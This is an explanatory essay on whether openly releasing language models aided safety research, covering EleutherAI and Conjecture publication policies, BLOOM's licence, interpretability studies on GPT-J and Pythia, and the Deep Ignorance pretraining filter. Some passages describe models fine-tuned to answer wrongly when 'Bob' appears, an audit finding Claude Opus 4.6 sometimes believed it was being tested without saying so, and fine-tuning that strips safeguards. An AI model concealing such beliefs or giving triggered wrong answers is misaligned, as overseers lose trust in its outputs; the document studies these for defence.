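Leahy has denied that Conjecture marked a deep change in his beliefs, and the two policies do have a good deal in common, since both allow some publication and some secrecy. But at EleutherAI the person who wanted to hold something back usually had to argue for it, while at Conjecture the person who wants to publish does. When nobody is sure, or nobody has time to argue, the EleutherAI policy usually leads to publication and the Conjecture policy to secrecy.

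### BLOOM's licence

BigScience tried to influence what people did with its model after they had downloaded it. Its Responsible AI License, or RAIL, dates from 19 May 2022, two months before the release of BLOOM. In it, BigScience (2022) gave everyone permission to copy, alter, host and share the model free of charge. In return, users agreed to 13 restrictions. They may not use BLOOM:

- to break any law, or to exploit or harm children;
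- to spread false information in order to hurt people, or personal information that could hurt someone;
- to publish text without making clear that a machine wrote it;
- to harass, defame or impersonate people;
- to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights;
- to discriminate against people over their behaviour, personality or legally protected characteristics, or to manipulate vulnerable groups in harmful ways;
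- to give medical advice or interpret medical results;
- for law enforcement, the justice system, immigration or asylum, for example to predict who will commit a crime.

The restrictions also cover altered versions of BLOOM and any model trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it. People who share the model or run it as an online service must put the same restrictions in their agreements with users. BigScience claimed no rights over the text users generate, but made them accountable for it. It also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, and told users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

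Several of these bans cover harmless or useful work. A clinic may not use BLOOM to explain test results, even if a doctor carefully checks the explanations. That may reflect doubts about the model's accuracy, since BigScience based some of the restrictions on the limitations described in BLOOM's model card. In the online discussion *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher called murawaki objected to the rule on machine-written text. Murawaki works on hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, which could one day help people get round censorship. The method fails if the text is labelled as machine-written. BigScience promised to discuss the point.

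The list also does not mention speeding up AI development, so the licence did not address the objection that BLOOM was capabilities research.

### Who could enforce it?

A licensor has to notice a violation before enforcing a licence, and BigScience can't see what people do with copies on their own machines. Its right to restrict misuse remotely also has little force, because BLOOM can run offline. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that more developers are adopting such licences and that a French government body prefers models that have them, but that researchers still know too little about how well they work.

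Enforcing BLOOM's licence also requires someone with the right to sue. The licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", a large and temporary workshop. It defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorised, and it names no court and no country's law. In August 2022 BigScience adapted the licence for other models with few changes. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a commentary on that family of licences, explains that when a licence does not address enforcement, the parties can sue for breach of the agreement and the owner of the intellectual property can sue for infringement. A person harassed by someone using BLOOM is normally neither a party nor the owner, and so could not sue on either ground.

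There may be a way round this. The commentary describes a lawsuit by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy argued that, as a buyer of Vizio televisions, it could enforce the open-source licence on their software even though it hadn't written that software. The case can be seen as a dispute over whether the licence was meant to benefit buyers like the Conservancy. A victim of misuse could try the same argument with BLOOM's licence.

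A lawsuit to enforce BLOOM's license might fail even if the right party brought it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable under US law, since a court could see them as purely functional. In that case, it is unclear whether BigScience had anything to license. A breach-of-contract claim might also fail, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that try to control copying. Henderson and Lemley found that people routinely broke AI developers' terms, but no developer had ever sued for damages or an injunction. Developers had only suspended some accounts, which would not work for BLOOM because people can run it at home without an account.

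Another weakness of BLOOM's licence is that its copyright permission is irrevocable, and the licence names only one event that will end any of a user's rights, a patent lawsuit. A lawyer for BigScience could reply that the permission is subject to the licence's terms and so never covered the banned uses, but no court has had to decide the question.

The licence probably still affects organisations that have lawyers and a reputation to lose. A hospital or an insurance company will tend to obey terms that nobody could enforce against it, and a hosting site can take down a copy that violates them. A fraudster will ignore them, so the licence mostly restrains the people who were least likely to cause harm. Henderson and Lemley don't want stronger private terms, because they think these would discourage honest research and competition. They would rather legislators banned harmful uses directly.

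### Where the positions differ

The debate is over whether to publish models somewhat behind the leading ones, as all of EleutherAI's models were. Hardly anyone involved wants to publish a model far beyond everything else in existence. EleutherAI's quadrillion-parameter limit ruled that out, and Leahy's rule against exceeding the state of the art is stricter.

| Position | What it would release | Who decides | What evidence should change its mind |
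| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open release (EleutherAI's published argument, LAION) | Models, data and code, unless they are exceptionally dangerous | The group that made them | Serious harm by people who could never have trained a model; little safety research that needed the weights |
| Withholding by default (Conjecture) | Only work that has passed a review | The project team, a coordinator and trusted outsiders | Important safety findings that depended on open models; signs that leading companies learned little from the releases |
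| Release by release (Leahy's account of EleutherAI; BigScience, which added conditions) | Models behind the state of the art, if the expected good outweighs the harm | The group, each time | Releases that did much more harm than the group expected; signs that it never actually holds anything back |

Withholding is the hardest of the three to test. Published models lead to papers and abuse cases that anyone can count. If withholding prevents harm, there is no event to record, and if it keeps safety researchers from making a discovery, they don't know what they missed. The public record will therefore contain far more evidence about the good and bad effects of the releases than about the effects of Conjecture's secrecy.

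## Did the released models and tools advance interpretability?

If the case for open release is right, outsiders should have used the models for safety research they couldn't otherwise have done, most likely in interpretability. EleutherAI itself turned to interpretability in late 2022. Other organisations were releasing large models by then, so it felt free to do the research it had originally wanted such models for. It also thought ordinary machine learning researchers could pick up interpretability easily, which matters to a group that relies on volunteers.

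The models all work in roughly the same way. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers called its state. Each layer reads the states and adds to them, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's state. Within a layer, attention copies information from one token to another, and the MLP, a block of simple units called neurons, processes each token separately.

### Editing facts in GPT-J

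David Bau's group at Northeastern University studied where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues gave a model the start of a sentence about where the Space Needle is and recorded all of the model's internal states. They ran the sentence again with random noise added to the numbers representing "Space Needle", and the model stopped answering "Seattle". Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one state from the clean run. The states that did most to bring back "Seattle" were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and the MLPs there seemed to be responsible for the effect.

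Meng and colleagues treated one matrix in such an MLP, W, as a lookup table. A vector k that stands for the subject goes in, and a vector v that carries facts about it comes out, so v = Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changed the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* is the vector for "Space Needle", C summarises the input vectors when the model reads ordinary text, and Λ is the error v* − Wk*, scaled so that the new matrix returns exactly v*. Of all the matrices that return v*, this one changes the rest of the table least.

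*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) developed a method for changing individual facts stored in a model, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, and repeated the tests on GPT-J, which is four times as large. A follow-up, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spread the changes over several layers and altered up to 10,000 facts at once in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B.

The editing has held up better than the explanation behind it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which also used GPT-J, found that the noise experiment was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edited models are also bad at working out what else an edit should change, as *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) showed. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still place it in the United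 States. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

This matters for safety because developers want to delete dangerous knowledge from models, and a fact stored in many places is hard to remove. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

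### What Pythia's training record allowed

GPT-J let researchers study a finished model, and Pythia also let them study how a model develops during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. (EleutherAI's lower figure of 19 million for the smallest size leaves out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.) The team trained each size once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps.

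Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model, including several from the first few hundred steps, when a model changes fastest. Among the other open model families they compared, GPT-Neo had at least 30 checkpoints per model, BLOOM had eight and OPT had two. They also published a tool that reconstructs which text a model was trained on at each step.

With all this, a researcher can return to a point in training, change one thing and rerun the rest. Biderman and colleagues went back to a point 7% before the end, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training. The resulting models relied less on stereotypes when matching pronouns to occupations, and the largest one they tried, with 6.9 billion parameters, became biased in the opposite direction. The pronouns must have caused the change, because everything else in training stayed the same.

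Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, which is a privacy problem if a passage contains somebody's address. Biderman and colleagues tested whether the order of the training text affects which passages are memorised. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They expected models to memorise more of the text they were trained on late, because they would have had less time to absorb it. Instead, the memorised passages were spread evenly through training, and the number in each batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate λ. They concluded that developers can't prevent memorisation by moving sensitive text to the beginning or end. They still advised putting it at the beginning, so that engineers would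 notice a problem before they had paid for the whole run.

Researchers at Cambridge and ETH Zürich then used the same models to reach a different answer. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences. A model gets better at predicting all text as it trains, so they subtracted the improvement on text it had never seen from the improvement on text it had:

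memorisation = (trained text after − trained text before) − (unseen text after − unseen text before)

Lesci and colleagues measured memorisation by comparing how much a model's score improved on text it had trained on with how much it improved on unseen text. If the score on a batch rises from −100 just before the model trains on it to −80 at a later checkpoint, while the score on unseen text rises from −100 to −88, general improvement explains 12 of the 20 points and memorisation the other 8. They used about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 unseen ones. The models initially memorised text more strongly when they saw it early in training, but they later forgot much of it, and by the end of the first pass through the data they remembered the most recent text best. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer.

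So the order of the training text matters, at least by this measure. Lesci and colleagues attributed the disagreement to different measures and statistics. This is plausible, because a model can become noticeably better at predicting a passage without being able to recite it. They also advised putting sensitive text early, but their reason was that the model would forget more of it.

EleutherAI had also hoped that cheap models could give warning of what an expensive one would memorise. They mostly can't. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues compared the passages that different Pythia models could recite:

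| Model used as a warning | Share of the 12-billion-parameter model's memorised passages that it had also memorised |
| --- | --- |
| 70 million parameters | 20% |
| 1.4 billion | 55% |
| 6.9 billion | 80% |
| 12 billion, about 16% of the way through training | 50% |
| 12 billion, about 86% of the way through | 92% |

A developer would therefore have to spend most of the money before getting a reliable warning. Lesci and colleagues did find that small models can be used to predict the average memorisation of batches at different times in large models, but that average doesn't show whether a particular address will leak.

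Researchers have made some progress since. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that passages a Pythia model will eventually memorise start to look different within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. But they studied only 128 passages per model, and could not get the models to recite 10–20% of the passages they had sampled from EleutherAI's list of memorised ones, which they suspect is due to tiny numerical differences between computers. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports success at predicting, before fine-tuning starts, which passages a model will memorise. Removing the riskiest passages barely reduced the model's usefulness.

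None of this has solved the privacy problem. But outsiders could check and correct EleutherAI's own claims, which they could not have done with the weights alone, because EleutherAI had also published the training data, the order of the training data and the checkpoints.

### The tuned lens

A model makes its prediction at the last layer. In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, looked at what GPT-2 would have predicted if it had stopped earlier, by applying the model's final step to the states of earlier layers. This "logit lens" gives readable guesses in some models and nonsense in others, because the layers don't all represent information in the same way.

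The tuned lens adds a small translator for each layer. Belrose and colleagues described it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on some text and take the state h at layer ℓ.
2. Multiply it by a matrix and add a vector, to get Aₗh + bₗ. This is the translator, and each layer has its own.
3. Apply the model's own final step, which turns the result into a probability for every possible next token.
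4. Compare these probabilities, q, with the model's real prediction, p, using the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q). Adjust Aₗ and bₗ to make it smaller, and leave the model itself alone.

If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It is zero when the two distributions match. After training on a large amount of text, the lens shows how the model's prediction develops from layer to layer.

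A trained lens might learn to make its own predictions from information the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by interfering with the directions in the model's internal states that most affected the lens's predictions, and found that these tended to affect the model's predictions too. They tested the lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found it more reliable than the logit lens. They also used the sequence of early predictions to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in the text it reads.

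This is EleutherAI's work by any standard. According to the group, Igor Ostrovsky, nostalgebraist and Biderman developed the idea in early 2022. The work stalled after Ostrovsky started a company, and Belrose resumed it. She had come to the group after a friend told her about the research in its open channels, and she wrote that she "definitely couldn't have" done her work there without its computing and volunteers.

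Newer lenses have partly overtaken it. Anthropic's Jacobian lens also uses one linear map per layer, but computes that map by measuring how small changes to a state affect what comes later and averaging over many examples. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the noisiest examples and more reliably reveals intermediate concepts the model uses in its reasoning. Shone and Dunlap also question how much the layers differ, because they found that what a neuron adds to the state keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

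### Models built to give wrong answers

A model may give a wrong answer to a question even when it contains the right one. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting the right answer "eliciting latent knowledge", and a solution would be most useful where people can't check the answer themselves. To test a method, researchers need a model that demonstrably contains the right answer but gives a different one.

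For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Belrose and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models, along with Llama 2 and Mistral, on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to make systematic mistakes when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The researchers then trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, to tell true statements from false ones.

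"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tested probes on models finetuned to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The probes usually tracked the truth even when the model answered wrongly, especially in the middle layers. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the performance (measured as AUROC) lost when "Bob" appeared, and 75% on questions harder than any it had trained on. The result on harder questions matters more, since people don't need a probe for questions they can already answer.

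These results are encouraging, but the models were easy cases. They had learned to make mistakes on cue, and they still needed the correct answer for when Bob was absent. A model that learned to deceive people during ordinary training might represent the truth in a form that is harder to extract, or represent the falsehood as true. The quirky models are more useful as a minimum test for new methods.

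### Sparse autoencoders

Reading a model neuron by neuron often fails because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a model represents concepts as directions that overlap slightly. A state of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but with some overlap the model can represent more than 512 concepts if most of them are absent from most text.

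A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, took the states x of small Pythia models and trained a second network to describe each one with a few entries from a long list, or dictionary, of features:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is the direction of one feature, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list c says how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ is the state rebuilt from those features. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

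L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second penalizes the network for every feature it uses by adding up the strengths of all the features and multiplying the sum by a constant, α.

Suppose a state has only two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features that point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The state can be described as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both descriptions rebuild the state perfectly, but with α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the first description and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second. Training would settle on a strength of 4.95 rather than 5, because the error of 0.0025 and the penalty of 0.495 add up to only 0.4975. The penalty thus makes feature strengths slightly too low, so the rebuilt state never exactly matches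 the original.

To judge thousands of features, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 responded to words beginning with "w". The lowest-scoring feature was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which did not predict where it was active.

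In the early layers, the features scored well above the directions that other standard methods found, on average, but this advantage shrank deeper in the model and had nearly gone by the last layer. The features also made it easier to change a model's output. In sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ___", the researchers could switch the model to a different name by altering fewer features than they needed with principal component analysis, an older way of splitting up data. Some features had obvious effects. For example, removing one that responded to apostrophes mostly made the model less likely to write "s" next.

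The rebuilt states lost a lot of information, however. When Cunningham and colleagues substituted them for the original states in one layer of the smallest Pythia model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across, so the substitution made the model much worse at predicting text. The method also worked poorly on MLPs, where many features never became active.

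### Who gets the credit

A reader objected when EleutherAI presented this paper as its own work. The reader thought that people at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had done most of it, and that EleutherAI had only supplied computing power, just as OpenAI had supplied free use of its models.

Three of the five authors, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs, gave EleutherAI as an affiliation, and only Lee Sharkey gave Apollo. Biderman explained that Cunningham had opened a thread in the server's community projects channel in June 2023 and the work had moved there. EleutherAI lets volunteers on such projects use its name, and these three chose to.

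The reader was therefore wrong about Apollo, but an affiliation is weak evidence of a group's contribution when anyone on a project can choose it. The idea for this paper, one of the best known from an open server, came from an earlier report that Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published while at Conjecture, a company that kept its work secret by default. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs led the new project as equal contributors. CoreWeave provided the computing through EleutherAI, but Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one processor, so they might have found the computing elsewhere. A training programme called MATS supported Cunningham, Open Philanthropy supported Robert Huben, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which had turned EleutherAI down, supported Riggs.

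The method would have been developed without any of them. Within a month, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used sparse autoencoders on a small Anthropic model. EleutherAI deserves credit for providing a place where people from several programmes could work together and the Pythia models they studied, though GPT-2 would probably have worked too. EleutherAI deserves much more credit for the tuned lens and the quirky models. Biderman and Belrose discussed all three projects with Open Philanthropy before it recommended its grant.

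### Do networks need untangling?

Sparse autoencoders became very popular, but some of their strongest supporters later lost interest. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the autoencoders were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, described the team's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to work on specific safety problems.

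The more basic challenge is that neurons may have been readable all along. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can trace a model's computations through about as few MLP neurons as autoencoder features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition, a car detector in an image model that seemed to spread into unrelated dog detectors. Cammarata now thinks the researchers misread that evidence, because nothing later in the network recovered the car signal from the dog detectors.

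Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many of the odd combinations make sense as extensions of an earlier job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activity, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

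Shone and Dunlap got a similar result with a different measure. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their examples also show why the older research looked so discouraging. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, two unrelated subjects, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

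Readable neurons could still be too numerous to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), points out that its sparsity figures come from a single model, which needed only 7.8% of the neurons in its active parts to keep its error within 2.9% of normal. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons overall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

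The new results refute Cunningham and colleagues less directly than it might seem, because they concern neurons in the MLPs, where the group's autoencoders had worked badly. The group had mostly studied the states that pass between layers. Those states have no neurons, and the group found their individual numbers no easier to interpret than random directions, so an autoencoder may still be useful there. Researchers also still use the method for particular jobs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites work that applies it to removing knowledge, steering refusals and filtering training data. But the hope in 2023 was to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that the model contained nothing dangerous. Nobody has done this, and the largest teams no longer make it their main goal.

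### Shared tools

EleutherAI's most widely used tool is probably the LM Evaluation Harness, which runs standard tests on language models. It gives researchers a common way to score those tests, which matters because small changes in scoring can outweigh the differences between models. According to EleutherAI, if researchers score a multiple-choice exam by the probability a model gives to the text of the right answer, and not just its letter, the result can improve by about as much as if the model had grown from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI's documentation says that hundreds of papers have used the harness, and Hugging Face built its public ranking of open models on it. But testing isn't interpretability, and companies can use the harness to advertise stronger models as easily as researchers can use it to study them.

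TransformerLens and Neuronpedia bear more directly on interpretability, though neither belongs to EleutherAI. TransformerLens, Nanda's library, saves researchers from writing new code for each model they want to look inside. Neuronpedia, a website run by a group called Decode, lets people look up features and neurons without writing any code. The best evidence of the tools' value is who relies on them, since downloads of free software are a poor guide to how much research came of it. Anthropic's fellows put the demonstration of their improved lens on Neuronpedia. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a collaboration on the same site in which researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reproduced and extended recent work on tracing a model's computations. Rival companies seldom share the tools they use on their own products, but in this collaboration they shared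 them for work on open models.

### What the releases added

Without the releases, researchers would have lost some of this work and done the rest with other models:

| Work | What it needed | Nearest substitute at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing facts | Weights of a fairly large model | GPT-2 XL, which the group also used; Meta's OPT from May 2022 |
| Memorisation during training | Many checkpoints, the data and its order | None with all three across a wide range of sizes |
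| Tuned lens | Weights of several different models | GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM |
| Quirky models | Weights to fine-tune | Llama 2 and Mistral, which the researchers also used |
| Sparse autoencoders | Weights of a small model | GPT-2 |

GPT-J mattered most in the eleven months before OPT, when it was a convenient way to check whether a result from GPT-2 held in a larger model. After that, researchers who needed only weights could choose from many models released by companies. The neuron studies of 2026 use Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

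Pythia lasted longer because companies rarely publish their training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). In 2023 the chip company Cerebras released a family of models trained on the Pile, but without these checkpoints. Eichin and colleagues were still using Pythia in September 2026, citing its checkpoints, its training data and the existing searches for memorised passages. The Allen Institute for AI began releasing its OLMo models with data and checkpoints in 2024, so Pythia is no longer the only choice. But researchers had Pythia more than a year earlier, which is the clearest marginal benefit in this body of work.

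Nobody made a serious request for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B checkpoints, but within a week of Pythia's release EleutherAI counted two papers that cited it and a dozen people who had written in with enthusiasm. The obvious explanation is that Pythia was easier to use. Researchers had to ask for the GPT-NeoX checkpoints and needed expensive machines to run them, whereas anyone could download Pythia and run the smaller models on ordinary hardware. A single large model also can't show how anything changes with size. The first week's response is weak evidence of Pythia's value, because nobody plans, carries out and writes up a study that quickly, so the two papers must have been nearly finished before the release. The later work on memorisation is much stronger evidence.

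### From research to deployed systems

Companies have begun to use interpretability on the systems they sell. Goodfire lists an October 2025 report on a project with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, that put probes built on sparse autoencoders into production to detect personal data. This use follows most directly from the work on Pythia, although it protects customers' privacy rather than dealing with a model that misbehaves.

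Anthropic has used interpretability for that as well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model is trained to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so. A sparse autoencoder also encodes a state and rebuilds it, but uses a list of features instead of text. Autoencoders are decades old, though, and Anthropic was doing its own research on sparse ones in 2023, so EleutherAI probably doesn't deserve credit for the audit.

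Demand for such methods is growing. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team has shifted from seeking a full account of how networks work to uses that could help within 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes will miss more.

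Open models are useful for testing these methods before anyone relies on them. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap used open models to test whether neurons were useful for practical safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. EleutherAI's own work has also become more practical, most directly with Deep Ignorance, a project that filters dangerous material out of the training text.

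So far, the volunteers' models and tools have changed how researchers study language models much more than how companies make those models safe. The strongest example of their use for safety, the Opus audit, took place inside a company, on a model whose weights outsiders have never had.

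## Can an openly released model be made hard to misuse?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove most of its safeguards. Developers usually make a model safe by fine-tuning it to refuse harmful requests, but the model has already learned the relevant facts in pretraining, and further fine-tuning can undo the refusals.

A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives attempts to remove it by further training. In 2025, safeguards generally had poor tamper resistance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo existing methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters. The researchers tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, on the theory that fine-tuning can't revive something a model never learned.

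The project was a collaboration between EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Stella Biderman had the original idea. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper of the institute led the attacks on the finished models. Several companies had already said they filtered their training data for safety, but none had published what they removed or how much it helped. In a blog post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI attributes the companies' not publishing these details to commercial secrecy and fear of copyright lawsuits, neither of which applied to it.

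### How the filter works

The researchers wanted to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. To avoid handling dangerous material, they worked with "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless in itself but comes from neighbouring areas of research. They took 24,453 documents of this kind, along with a test, from an existing collection, WMDP-Bio.

The filter has two stages:

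1. **A blocklist.** A language model extracted key terms from the WMDP documents, which produced a list of about 6,000. A computer then searched every document in the training data for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into the training set, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed in this way.
2. **A classifier.** A small model, trained on 198,184 examples, read each flagged document and estimated the probability that it contained proxy knowledge. This stage can rescue innocent documents, such as health advice that tells people to cover their coughs so as not to spread pathogens.

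The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They usually kept a flagged document only if the classifier's estimated probability that it was harmful was below about 1%. With a threshold of 50%, the same filter would have removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

Their "strong" filter removes every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents used in annealing, a final stage of training on more specialised and instructive text. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but adds the classifier for the annealing data, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The researchers replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with flagged documents that had passed the classifier, so that the models would still train on a similar amount of science. O'Brien later said that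 this kind of replacement prevented most of the damage to the models' knowledge of ordinary biology.

They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as one of the Pythia models. One was trained on the unfiltered data and was otherwise identical to the rest, so any difference in the models' knowledge must have come from the filtering or chance.

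Filtering was cheap. The researchers estimated the computation needed to train one model as

C = 8.32 × P × D = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² operations

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 8.32 is a factor they measured on their own machines. Using both stages on all of the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as much. About half of that went on generating examples to train the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. Checking a document also costs the same however large the model is, so for bigger models the percentage should be smaller.

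### What the proxy test measures

The WMDP-Bio test has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on virology, genetic methods, bioterrorism and related subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, higher than their unfiltered model scored on the cleaned-up questions.

They therefore used two stricter versions of the test. The first leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second, a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions, gives the model each answer separately. The model rates how likely each one is, and the researchers count the most likely as its choice. This makes it harder to succeed by comparing the wording of the answers.

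Both versions of the test measure whether a model knows certain facts, not whether it could help somebody make a weapon, which might also require planning, interpreting images, using software or working out why an experiment had failed. A model without the background knowledge would probably be less helpful, but the researchers did not test this. The models were also weak for their size, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original test and used their remaining computing resources for filtering experiments.

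### Scores before and after filtering

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Proxy biology, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Finishing a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

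Filtering brought the models down to roughly the level of guessing on the cloze test. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered ones still scored 9 or 10 points above it. EleutherAI describes the results as near random chance, which is fair for the cloze test but overstates the effect on the multiple-choice test. The remaining points might reflect real knowledge, or some trick for answering multiple-choice questions that filtering didn't remove.

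The weak filter did not measurably harm general ability. The model's average score on the four general tests rose by almost two points, but nearly all of that came from LAMBADA, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering makes models better. The strong filter, which removed roughly a twelfth of the documents, lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the average by half a point. These losses are small for that much filtering, and they led EleutherAI to conclude that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

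### Training the knowledge back in

An attacker who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it what the filter removed. The researchers tried this by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. One attack took about 17 hours on two processors.

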